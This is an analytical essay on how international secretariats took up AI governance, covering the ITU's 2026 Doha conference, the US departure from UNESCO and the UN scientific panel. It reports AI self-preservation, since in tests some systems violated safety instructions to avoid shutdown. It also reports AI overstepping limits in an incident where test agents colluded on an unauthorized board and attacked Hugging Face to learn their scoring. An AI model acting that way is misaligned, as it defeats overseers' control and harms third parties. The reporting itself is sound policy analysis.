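The staff's expertise explains more of what came afterwards. For example, governments set up the Global Partnership on AI as their own body, then found that they needed the OECD secretariat. According to Natorski, the dominance of Canada and France, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate had strained the partnership before it merged with the OECD's AI work.

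UNESCO's move into AI is best explained by Littoz-Monnet's argument that staff use outside experts to enter a new field, although governments regained some control in the final negotiations.

Liu's theory fits UNESCO poorly, since UNESCO expanded into AI while the United States was not a member. Staff who lose their most important member state may look for another, and Japan, which paid for part of the drafting, would be an obvious candidate. Liu's current study of what organizations do after a major state withdraws may show whether this is common.

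The ITU is the clearest case of staff initiative. Its leaders started the summit with a private partner and kept it going after governments failed to agree on a resolution. Hall's argument that the head of an organization decides whether it expands fits this case better than Liu's or Natorski's argument, but it applies to the summit and its related programmes, not to the ITU's technical standards.

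António Guterres took the initiative at the UN Secretariat, but governments cut back his plans, which is good evidence that they had real control. In 2018 he had little reason to expect American support, though he may have expected it when he made his plans. Natorski's remark about the UN's active bureaucracies describes this case more accurately than the chapter's main conclusion does.

Liu's idea that staff anticipate what powerful members want is the hardest of these explanations to test, because a correct guess leaves no trace. Internal memos about abandoned proposals would be much better evidence than public ones.

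By 2023 dozens of governments were discussing AI at the UN, and they would surely have asked some international organization to work on it even if no secretariat had started on its own initiative. Secretariat staff probably had less influence over whether AI became an international subject than over when it did, which organizations got the work, and whether those organizations treated it as a question of economic growth, ethics or development.

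## What happens when governments object to the expansion?

The United States helped write the ITU's mandate on AI in 2022, but in October 2026 it tried to remove much of that mandate. It proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214 and barring the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics. The proposal was for the plenipotentiary conference held in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November.

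Governments can also leave an organization, vote against its plans, withhold their dues or build something new elsewhere. They have done all of these since 2025, though often for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### The American proposal

According to the ITU's register, the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) arrived on 25 October, fifteen days before the conference opened. It was one of 287 documents from member states. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, drew attention to it in *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a CircleID opinion piece that argues for keeping the resolution. According to Rutkowski, the United States also wanted to remove references to members' shared concerns about AI.

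The new name almost certainly came from Donald Trump. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would now say "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He hoped the rest of the world would follow, and he rejected global control of the technology (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He also called proposals for international supervision "globalist" and compared AI safety advocates' warnings to warnings about climate change (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*).

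The change of name could have narrowed the resolution, because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If members had adopted the word in that sense, the resolution would no longer have covered most of what the ITU does, such as its work on image formats that use neural networks. If they had adopted it as a synonym for "AI", the ITU would have had a term that no other international organization uses.

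The ban would have had a more predictable effect. The ITU could have kept its standards for using machine learning in networks, and probably its farming and disaster projects. But it also coordinates the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance with UNESCO, helps support the scientific panel and runs the new AI for Good Commission. Under a rule against supporting AI governance, staff would probably have had to stop work on at least the Dialogue. The United States was therefore objecting to the part of the ITU's AI work that is furthest from telecommunications.

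The United States had taken a different view in 2022. Its joint draft with Canada, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), was merged by members with a European draft to form the resolution. The adopted text, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), opens by recalling the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which the Trump administration formally rejected in March 2025. That rejection put the resolution in conflict with American policy on development as well as on AI.

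The United States also wanted to change the ITU's direction more generally. In the main paper to which the AI proposal was attached, it asked for no change to the ITU's constitution or convention and preferred to act through "more dynamic mechanisms", meaning resolutions. In talks on the strategic plan for 2028 to 2031, the United States wanted to cut the text back to the ITU's "core mission and goals". It also opposed attaching a "situational analysis", a description of the conditions in which the ITU works, to the resolution that contains the plan, because it considered such background helpful but out of place in a resolution. It may also have had a practical reason, since staff could later cite anything in a resolution as something members had agreed.

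### What other governments wanted

The European Union had settled its position in June, well before the American proposal. In the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), ministers asked the ITU to focus on its mandate and avoid duplicating other organizations' work. They also supported its work with other UN agencies on the benefits of "trustworthy and human-centric AI", citing the AI for Good summits as an example.

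The EU, however, wanted "zero nominal growth" in the contributory unit, so dues would stay the same in francs while inflation reduced what they could buy. European governments thus approved of the summits but preferred that others pay for them, which is an easy position to hold while sponsors cover most of the cost.

CEPT, the wider European group of telecoms authorities, treated AI as a subject for cooperation between regions. In April, *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) listed AI under "common ground for collaboration", along with satellites and submarine cables.

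Five other proposals dealt with Resolution 214, one each from CEPT, Australia, the African Telecommunications Union and the Arab states, and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls all five modest. Some may have predated the American text, so they were not necessarily replies to it. But they show that governments from several regions, including India and China, which often disagree, wanted to adjust the ITU's role in AI without abolishing it. The RCC, a group of mostly former Soviet states, also included the opportunities and risks of AI among the themes of its proposals for the conference.

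The quarrel over AI was part of an older one about how far the ITU's responsibilities should extend. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* describes this as the main issue in Doha. African governments had proposed changes to how members review a telecommunications treaty, and other proposals concerned the domain name system and internet addresses. The EU opposed any substantive revision of the treaty. Western governments have long suspected that the ITU would use a new subject to gain a say over the internet, so they would have had some of these worries about AI even if they had liked every project.

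### What members decided in Doha

The text that members adopted is not public. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the collected decisions of the conference, on 27 November, but only authorized users can open them. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed. Delegations can fail to sign for ordinary reasons, such as having already gone home, so the 21 that attended but didn't sign did not necessarily object.

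The ITU's public summary, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), gives some idea of the result. It lists the priorities members agreed on, apparently from the closing announcement. The first is to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". Members also supported international AI standards and help for developing countries that need AI skills.

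| What the United States proposed | What the public summary shows |
|---|---|
| Replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" | The summary uses "AI" throughout |
| Remove references to shared concerns | The item on AI mentions security but no other concern; an item on children mentions the risks of new technologies |
| Bar support for AI governance, regulation and ethics | The item on AI contains none of these words, and the summary mentions no ban |

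The United States probably failed to change the name. A new official term for AI would have been the most newsworthy decision of the conference, and the ITU's staff would have had to use it. The outcome on governance is much less certain. Members may have rejected the ban or accepted a softer limit that staff did not want to advertise. A resolution confined to standards, security and skills would suit the United States fairly well, even if it kept the old name.

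Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reports that governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI. This is consistent with either outcome, because the ITU's work on standards and training can grow even if its work on governance stops.

The rules gave the secretariat an advantage. ITU members usually settle resolutions by consensus, and if they can't agree on an amendment, the existing text stays in force. In 2018 no resolution on AI existed, so a deadlock left staff with neither permission nor a prohibition. In 2026 a deadlock would have left the 2022 mandate in place. It is therefore harder for a government to narrow a mandate than to block its adoption, which gives staff a good reason to seek a resolution even when they already do the work.

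Staff kept working on their AI projects while members argued. On 16 November, a week into the conference, the ITU (2026) announced the Antalya AI Pledge with the Turkish presidency of that year's UN climate summit. Companies, governments and others who sign it commit to measurable steps to limit AI's environmental impact, such as using low-emission power. The pledge is voluntary, but asking companies to change how they run AI comes close to governance. It also concerns climate change, another subject that the Trump administration wanted international organizations to drop.

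Staff may have been choosing their words more carefully, though the evidence is slight. In March, one of the three headings in the ITU's report on AI was "Standards and Policy". The public summary in November kept standards but left out policy. At the opening in Doha, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin talked about helping countries with "emerging technologies" that are advancing faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). These may be ordinary variations in wording. If they are deliberate, they concede little, because "emerging technologies" includes AI and much else.

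### 164 votes for the Secretary-General

On 12 November members re-elected Bogdan-Martin, an American, for a second four-year term. Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) reports that 164 of the 173 states that voted chose her and that she needed 83. A required majority of 83 means there were only 164 or 165 valid votes, so she won all of them or all but one, and almost certainly had no opponent. The rest of the 173 were presumably abstentions or spoiled ballots.

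The result shows that very few governments were dissatisfied enough with her leadership to withhold their vote. She had started the review of the ITU's AI activities and asked for money for them, so the result also suggests that her enthusiasm for AI lost her little support.

The vote wasn't an endorsement of the AI programme, though. States choose a Secretary-General for many reasons, including nationality, regional bargains and the state of the satellite registry, and she had no rival, so they couldn't vote for someone who would have done less on AI. They also voted two weeks before the conference ended. The United States could support an American candidate and try to limit what her staff may do without contradicting itself, and having an American in charge may have been a reason to stay and negotiate. In the priorities that Gulf Times reports from her press conference, she put connecting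 the two billion people still offline first and referred to "safe and resilient innovation" without naming AI.

### Leaving UNESCO

In July 2025 the United States announced that it would withdraw from UNESCO, effective 31 December 2026. The State Department complained that UNESCO promoted "divisive social and cultural causes", focused too much on the UN's development goals, and had admitted Palestine as a member. AI ethics was not among its main complaints.

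AI was one of the reasons the Biden administration decided to rejoin UNESCO in 2023. American officials argued that China was filling the gap in the organization's work on AI and technology education. As Liu's theory would predict, the staff's choice to work on AI had helped to regain their most important member, but it was not enough to keep the United States in UNESCO after an election.

The American withdrawal will cost UNESCO less than the previous one. Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, put the American share at about 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget and said that no layoffs were planned. The American share of members' dues is much larger, at roughly 22 percent, but UNESCO depends less on dues than it did in 2011.

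UNESCO's staff have therefore found other funders, mostly before they needed them. They haven't retreated from AI or noticeably reworded the work, which doesn't fit well with Liu's finding that organizations contract when a major principal loses interest. But more of UNESCO's money is now tied to donors' wishes, and its ethics text has less influence over the country where many of the leading AI companies are based.

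In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system, but not from the ITU, which American companies need to coordinate satellite orbits and radio frequencies. A government that depends on an organization for one service has to contest its other work as a member, which is more or less what happened in Doha.

### Voting no and not paying

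In February 2026, the United States asked for a vote at the UN on the Secretary-General's list of members for the scientific panel on AI, and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

The argument that the panel would dictate policy was weak, since governments had already forbidden it to recommend policies. The complaint about the mandate was stronger but came late, because the Assembly had authorized the panel six months earlier. Still, only 117 states, about three-fifths of the membership, voted in favor, and more than 70 did not vote. The result shows that the United States was isolated, but not that every other state was enthusiastic.

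The secretariat went ahead anyway, and the panel produced its preliminary report in July, on schedule for the first Dialogue. UN staff have also continued to make proposals. Arete News reports that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times. Such a requirement is close to the kind of AI regulation that the United States had been telling international organizations to leave alone.

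Unpaid dues are a more serious threat than lost votes. At the end of 2025, members owed the UN's regular budget about $1.6 billion, most of which the United States owed. In January 2026, António Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse". The UN can't spend money it hasn't received, even if the Assembly has approved the budget. Guterres had already begun UN80, a programme of cuts and mergers, and the 2026 budget cut posts across the Secretariat by nearly a fifth.

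These cuts were not a response to the UN's work on AI. The digital office is so small that closing it would have saved almost nothing. It is unclear whether the office lost any of its six regular posts. The cuts are more likely to keep it from getting the ten new posts that governments refused in 2024, because a request for new staff is hard to defend while other departments are dismissing people.

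The office could turn to donors, who paid for its predecessor. Their money would keep the work going, but the office would lose the funding from all members that was Guterres's main gain in 2024. Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026. If Hall is right that the head of an organization decides whether it expands, the next Secretary-General's interest in AI may matter more to the office than the American vote.

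Satellite fees and sponsors protect the ITU from a general shortage of money at the UN. Such a shortage could therefore move AI work from New York to Geneva without any government deciding that it should.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has objected less to the UN's work on AI than to the influence of a few rich countries and companies over the technology. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to headquarter in the city. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials presented the organization as a way to share AI with developing countries, and in an accompanying action plan they supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance.

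The founder of a new organization can choose its subjects, first members and site, none of which China can choose at the UN. China may also need less help from existing secretariats than the governments Johnson and Urpelainen studied. It has its own AI industry and a large diplomatic service, so UN staff have less to offer in return for a say in the new organization's design.

China still takes part in the older bodies. It voted for the UN panel and joined India and Viet Nam in proposing changes to Resolution 214, and Chinese organizations help sponsor the ITU's summit. So the secretariats have had little reason to scale back their AI work, and there is no sign that they reworded it or had to replace lost money. A slower danger is that developing countries may have less use for the ITU's courses and UNESCO's assessments, which offer advice but little hardware, if they can get training and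 computing power from Shanghai.

### Duplication, expertise and accountability

Of the three main arguments governments make for limiting the secretariats, duplication is the most widely shared, because even supporters of the work raise it. The EU linked it to the UN80 reform initiative in its instructions for Doha, and the UN's budget advisers had made the same point about the digital office. But governments cause a good part of the duplication themselves. They created the Global Partnership on AI alongside the OECD, and a World AI Cooperation Organization adds another body.

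The objection that secretariats lack expertise is strong for some tasks and weak for others. Few people doubt that engineers at the ITU can agree on how machine learning should manage a mobile network, but it is less obvious why an organization with that background should help run a dialogue on governing AI. A secretariat can invite outside experts to a conference, but to evaluate a dangerous model it would need staff who can tell when a company's account of its tests is wrong.

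The third argument is that nobody elected the staff, and that a secretariat with sponsors can start projects its members never discussed. The AI for Good Commission is a fair example. Members can respond, as the ITU Council did in May when it demanded a full account of the summit's sponsorship. But governments are not always open themselves. Citizens can't look up whether their own government voted to keep AI ethics out of the ITU's mandate, because members restrict access to the text.

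Secretariats usually reply that they are doing what members asked. In 2025 the ITU justified its growing AI programme by citing "increasing demands from our members and stakeholders". The demand exists, but citing it is somewhat circular, because the ITU began holding its AI summit before its members passed any resolutions on AI, and people who attend a popular event tend to ask for more of it. The word "stakeholders" also lets the ITU count demands from sponsors and companies.

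The better reply to these objections is that poorer states have no other forum for discussing AI. Most of them belong to none of the smaller groups in which rich countries discuss it, and few can afford to send experts to several capitals. The proposals in Doha are better evidence for this than anything the secretariats have written about themselves. African and Arab governments submitted their own amendments on AI through their regional groups, which they would hardly have done if the ITU's role in AI mattered only to its staff.

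## Has the expansion helped or fragmented coordination on risks from advanced AI?

The expansion has helped governments share definitions and evidence about AI. It has done much less to help them check what the developers of advanced AI are doing, or respond together when a system causes serious damage.

Coordination improves if governments define terms the same way, rely on evidence that the organizations supply, obtain verifiable commitments from developers, and can act together after a serious incident. It gets worse if several organizations duplicate each other's work, if governments and companies can choose the forum with the weakest requirements, or if officials spend their time on the parts of AI that old mandates already cover. Researchers call a subject fragmented when several organizations have overlapping tasks and no agreed hierarchy. AI governance is clearly fragmented in this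 sense, but people disagree about how much that matters.

### One organization or several?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in older agreements on trade, security and the environment. One argument for a central organization is that it would have more power. The World Trade Organization's rules became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Environmental policy has no central organization. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to correct this.

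The argument from power depends on the assumption that strong states would support the central organization. Cihon and colleagues accept that the trade body had American backing and may have "simply manifested state power in institutional form". But the United States voted against even an AI scientific panel that can't recommend policies.

A central organization should also be cheaper than separate bodies, which each hold their own meetings, ask for their own reports and hire their own experts. Poorer countries and charities can't follow them all. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes roughly six weeks of 2026 in which the G7 invited AI executives to a leaders' summit in France, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the ITU held its own summit. But governments save money only if each new body or forum replaces an existing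 one. They did this when they merged the Global Partnership on AI into the OECD's work, but not when they created the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue.

The main arguments against a central organization are that it would be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. Lobbyists would also have a single target, and a body built for one set of problems might not adapt to the next. A powerful organization may have to settle for few members or weaken its rules to attract many. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, avoided most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

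These are good objections to a universal organization, but a central organization could have few member governments. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in about a month. The first report of the panel promised in the UN's Global Digital Compact came 22 months after the Compact. The number of governments that had to agree probably explains more of that difference than the number of organizations working on AI.

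Cihon and colleagues don't take a side. They warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and recommend monitoring whether the existing organizations contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. They suggest that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN Chief Executives Board could do this. Both have a stake in the arrangement they would be judging, a problem that also affected the UN system's white paper on AI governance. In a later article, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp applied the same reasoning to machines that could outperform people at every task, and again expected fragmentation to continue for the time being.

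### Choosing the most convenient forum

When several organizations cover a subject, a government can take it to the one most likely to give the answer it wants. Political scientists call this forum shopping. Rich countries moved intellectual property away from the UN's trade and development body and eventually into the World Trade Organization, over poorer countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines also left a stalled UN forum, and they won a ban elsewhere. Forum shopping is therefore harmful only when the new forum leads to weaker commitments than the old one would have.

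Forum shopping in AI is most likely to happen in technical standards. At least four bodies write them, including the ITU, so a company that dislikes one body's draft can work on another's instead. Cihon and colleagues also observed in 2020 that large AI companies had joined the OECD's expert group but showed less interest in UN meetings.

The United States has recently worked with the OECD on AI while opposing the UN panel and trying to narrow the ITU's mandate. This looks like forum shopping, but the OECD is not obviously the weakest forum. It collects safety reports from companies under the G7's Hiroshima process, and the UN has no equivalent.

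### Overlap as insurance and as experiment

Some researchers defend overlap because a group of organizations fails completely only if all of them fail at once, whereas if one central organization fails, everything fails with it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four organizations has a 1 in 4 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 256. If all four instead depend on one thing that has a 1 in 4 chance of failing, the chance that they all fail together is 1 in 4.

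The four secretariats share some dependencies. American politics affects the budgets of both UNESCO and the UN Secretariat. All four also rely mainly on what AI companies choose to tell them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that even government experts mostly receive the test results that developers decide to share. The insurance argument also requires the organizations to be able to do each other's jobs. They can back each other up in holding conferences, but not in carrying out inspections, which none of them can do.

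The other defence is that separate organizations can try different methods and copy what works. European lawmakers, for example, voluntarily adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. But experiments are useful only if somebody measures the results. The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely measure real-world effects. UNESCO's country assessments and the OECD's policy toolkit could both be excellent, but governments don't have the evidence to tell which deserves more funding.

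### Strengthening what already exists

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue for improving existing organizations before adding new ones. They reason that governments distrust each other because they see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and that the institutions that could reduce this distrust already overlap and adapt slowly. A powerful central agency would need more access to private companies' work than governments are likely to grant, and several smaller new bodies would add to the overlap. If existing organizations instead shared information and agreed on who does what, work could continue in one forum while talks stalled in another, and small agreements might build enough trust for larger ones.

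Roberts and colleagues take climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments stopped relying on one comprehensive agreement and encouraged cities and companies to act as well. Roberts and colleagues admit that AI involves more competition between states and more disagreement about values. The comparison is weaker still because partial cooperation helps less with the most serious AI risks than with climate change. A city that cuts its emissions helps a little whatever its neighbours do, but careful developers can't make up for one careless developer that loses control of a dangerous system.

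Roberts and colleagues also doubted that governments would manage to set up an expert body at the UN, and proposed the OECD as a stopgap. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI organizations, relays a related worry that an AI panel would have no earlier scientific assessments to build on, whereas the UN's climate panel had almost two decades of them. Governments created the AI panel in 2025, and it produced a report within three months of its first meeting. The sceptics were too pessimistic about whether this could happen, though getting rival governments to act on a report is much harder than writing one.

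### Do the organizations mean the same things?

Two document studies published in 2026 give different impressions of how well the organizations fit together.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) analysed 13 documents from 2018 to August 2025. Eight came from EU bodies, one each from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe, and none from the ITU. A legal researcher labelled the ideas in six of the documents by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team also ran BERTopic, a program that groups sentences by meaning, on all 13 documents. This produced 100 topics in the EU texts and 58 in the others, with 26 in common. Combining the two methods gave 157 concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes.

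They found broad agreement that trustworthy AI is achievable and that governments shouldn't govern it alone. But they found that organizations use terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" for different commitments, a pattern they call "same terminology, different values". Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness in AI, which every G20 member supports, although the EU and China have very different ideas of what it permits in facial recognition. Vague terms can make it easier for governments to sign a text but leave them with little to enforce.

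Golpayegani and colleagues also conclude that fragmentation persists and that limited coordination leaves organizations working in isolation. Their evidence for differences in language is decent, although more than half of it comes from the EU. Their evidence for poor coordination is weaker, because secretariats that coordinate closely could still publish texts with different emphases.

*Moving beyond competition*, a January 2026 Cambridge study by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, is more optimistic. They collected 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024. Of these, 363 came from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed these by hand and mapped the connections between them. Each organization started from its own mandate, such as trade or security, but their approaches came to complement each other over time,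 apparently without formal coordination. Turobov and colleagues recommend cooperation in five areas where governments have less to fear from each other: farming, education, health, the environment and cybersecurity.

Public documents tend to show agreement, since officials rarely use them to criticize another organization. A trade body and a military alliance also have few reasons to contradict each other about AI. The study doesn't treat UNESCO or the ITU as separate organizations, and it stops before governments agreed on the Global Digital Compact. Organizations that use similar language can still duplicate each other's work. For example, the OECD and the UN's advisers agreed that the world's AI policies should be tracked, but each had their own organization in mind for the job.

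The best evidence of a shared definition is that the UN Panel's description of AI systems closely follows the OECD's wording. The Panel describes them as inferring from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, with varying autonomy and adaptiveness. The secretariats have therefore come closer to agreeing on what an AI system is than on what a good one would be like.

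### What the UN Panel found about advanced AI

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Panel's 40 members, who include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, describe the report as a broad consensus and say that no member is expected to agree with every point.

The most serious findings concern AI agents that work with little supervision. According to the Panel, developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a good test result may not predict how the model will behave later. Having a person approve every step doesn't automatically improve the outcome either. The Panel thinks people should concentrate on uncertain or ethically difficult decisions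 and on work that software can't yet verify.

It also found that developers know far more than governments. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and decide for themselves what level of risk is too high. Outsiders have no standard way to verify either. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models.

Cybersecurity provides the most concrete examples. In spring 2026, a frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The ability to find such flaws can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. The Panel is less certain about biology. It reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but that scientists still poorly understand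 how large the danger is.

Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they may choose badly if they act now and be too late if they wait for better evidence. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said at the launch that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026).

Much of this was already available in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which came out five months earlier. Governments commissioned that report at the separate series of AI summits, and Bengio chairs it too. The Panel cites it for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma. This duplication isn't all waste, because a government that had no part in the summit report may take the Panel's more seriously. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers for the summit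 report, whereas the UN General Assembly appointed the Panel on behalf of a much larger group.

The Panel had to cover much besides advanced AI, and its report also deals with farming, education, jobs, languages, children and elections. Its examples of possible future specialized briefs include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not loss of control. Governments also kept military AI out of the Panel's remit, so it treats military uses of AI to make chemical or biological weapons as outside its scope, which is an awkward gap in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

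Secretariat staff were closely involved in the Panel's work. The UN's digital office coordinated it, and staff from the ITU and UNESCO served as rapporteurs. Three people from the UN's university helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or other support. The Panel concludes that a UN-based forum is "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and developers, a conclusion that suits the organizations that supplied the staff. But it also calls the existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and lists the ITU's summit and the OECD's partnership among them, so the staff who helped don't seem to have protected their own events from criticism.

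### What the first Global Dialogue did with the report

The Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel one hour to present its report, slightly less than it gave the opening ceremony. Governments then had two hours for speeches about sharing AI's benefits, before the sessions on particular subjects.

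António Guterres set out four priorities in his opening speech: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) also lists human oversight of AI systems among the agenda items. Participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

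CADE identifies gaps between countries, skills and infrastructure, human rights, children, and cooperation as recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary, but not loss of control. The ITU and UNESCO already had programmes on the listed themes, so their old mandates may have influenced what people talked about. *Mapping global AI governance* finds more generally that international organizations are highly active on AI but tend to fit new problems into existing frameworks.

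A more charitable explanation is that the governments attending would probably have raised skills and infrastructure whoever had organized the meeting. Most of them have no leading AI developer, and many of their citizens can't yet use the technology well. A forum that ignored those concerns would lose the broad attendance that makes it worth having. But no one can coordinate a response to the most dangerous systems through a discussion that leaves them out.

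The Dialogue produced a summary and no negotiated commitments, as its rules provided. The Panel has promised to take the discussion into account, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide preparations for the next meeting. This suggestion is sensible because a one-hour presentation doesn't ensure that governments will organize their talks around the evidence.

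The Global Dialogue also resembled the "AI Governance Dialogue" that the ITU held with 53 UN bodies on 10 July 2025, six weeks before the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, counted more than ten thousand participants from around 170 countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) offered the summary of the ITU meeting, "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", as a possible contribution to the UN's dialogue. A supporter of overlap could call the earlier event a useful rehearsal, but a small delegation might find it a burden to prepare for both.

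### Eight functions proposed in 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international governance of advanced AI might need. Four concern research and the spread of technology, and the other four concern rules and their enforcement. The list includes audits, licences and control of computing power, so there is little reason to worry that it was drawn up to suit developers, even though several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

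Ho and colleagues grouped the functions into four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific agreement, an organization to set and perhaps enforce standards, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. They left open whether governments should create new bodies or adapt existing ones. The table compares the international efforts they recorded in 2023 with the situation in late 2026. "None of the four" refers only to the OECD, UNESCO, the ITU and the UN Secretariat.

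| Function | International effort in 2023 | Who performs it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | British and American proposals at an early stage | Partly: researchers have agreed on priorities; none of the four runs a safety laboratory |
| Build agreement on opportunities and risks | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, ITU | The UN Panel, the OECD and the summit report |
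| Develop frontier AI | None listed | Almost entirely private companies; none of the four |
| Spread access to advanced AI | None listed | Partly: ITU and UNESCO offer training and advice; companies control access to the best models |
| Set safety norms and standards | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | These bodies, the OECD, UNESCO, the ITU and the G7, mostly through voluntary texts |
| Help countries apply standards | Little | OECD toolkit, UNESCO assessments, ITU training |
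| Monitor compliance | None listed | The OECD publishes company reports without checking them; the EU enforces its own law; no worldwide inspector |
| Control inputs such as chips | American, Japanese and Dutch export controls | National governments; none of the four |

The secretariats have made the most progress on functions that require no power over developers. They need only governments' permission to gather experts, draft principles and advise a ministry. Inspecting a company or limiting its computing power would require authority that governments have not offered, and staff initiative is unlikely to replace it.

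Safety research could be an exception, since it requires money and expertise more than legal authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out an agenda that includes assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure places to test models. An international organization could pay for some of this without inspecting anyone. But Ho and colleagues foresaw that researchers would need access to the most advanced models, which companies control, and that the best researchers might be more useful inside those companies.

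Several organizations now work on building general agreement and setting norms, which is the easiest work, so their efforts overlap most there. No organization inspects advanced AI on behalf of the world. Another conference or statement of principles would add little, but even a modest ability to verify a developer's claims would be new.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The eight functions do not include emergency response, although Maas and Villalobos listed it among the seven kinds of institution in their review. An incident in July 2026 shows why the eight functions should include it.

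During a cybersecurity test, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. No one had asked them to attack a real company, so the incident was a case outside the laboratory of the kind of behaviour the Panel had just described.

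It is uncertain whether any of the four organizations received a report, investigated or called governments together, because a company can brief officials in private and an organization can consult its members without announcing it. It is easier to establish what each organization had the means to do.

None of the secretariats had a channel through which developers were required to report. The OECD's incident monitor could record the break-in only after journalists had written about it. OpenAI files voluntary reports with the OECD on its safety practices, but these are too general and infrequent to give timely warning. OpenAI did notify UNCTAD, whose staff belong to the UN Secretariat, but as an affected organization, and any affected organization might receive such a notice. It isn't clear that the activity behind the notice was related to Hugging Face.

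The organizations were no better equipped to investigate, because they can't demand a company's records or enter its premises, and few of their staff could interpret the behaviour of a thousand interacting agents. METR did the technical investigation. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

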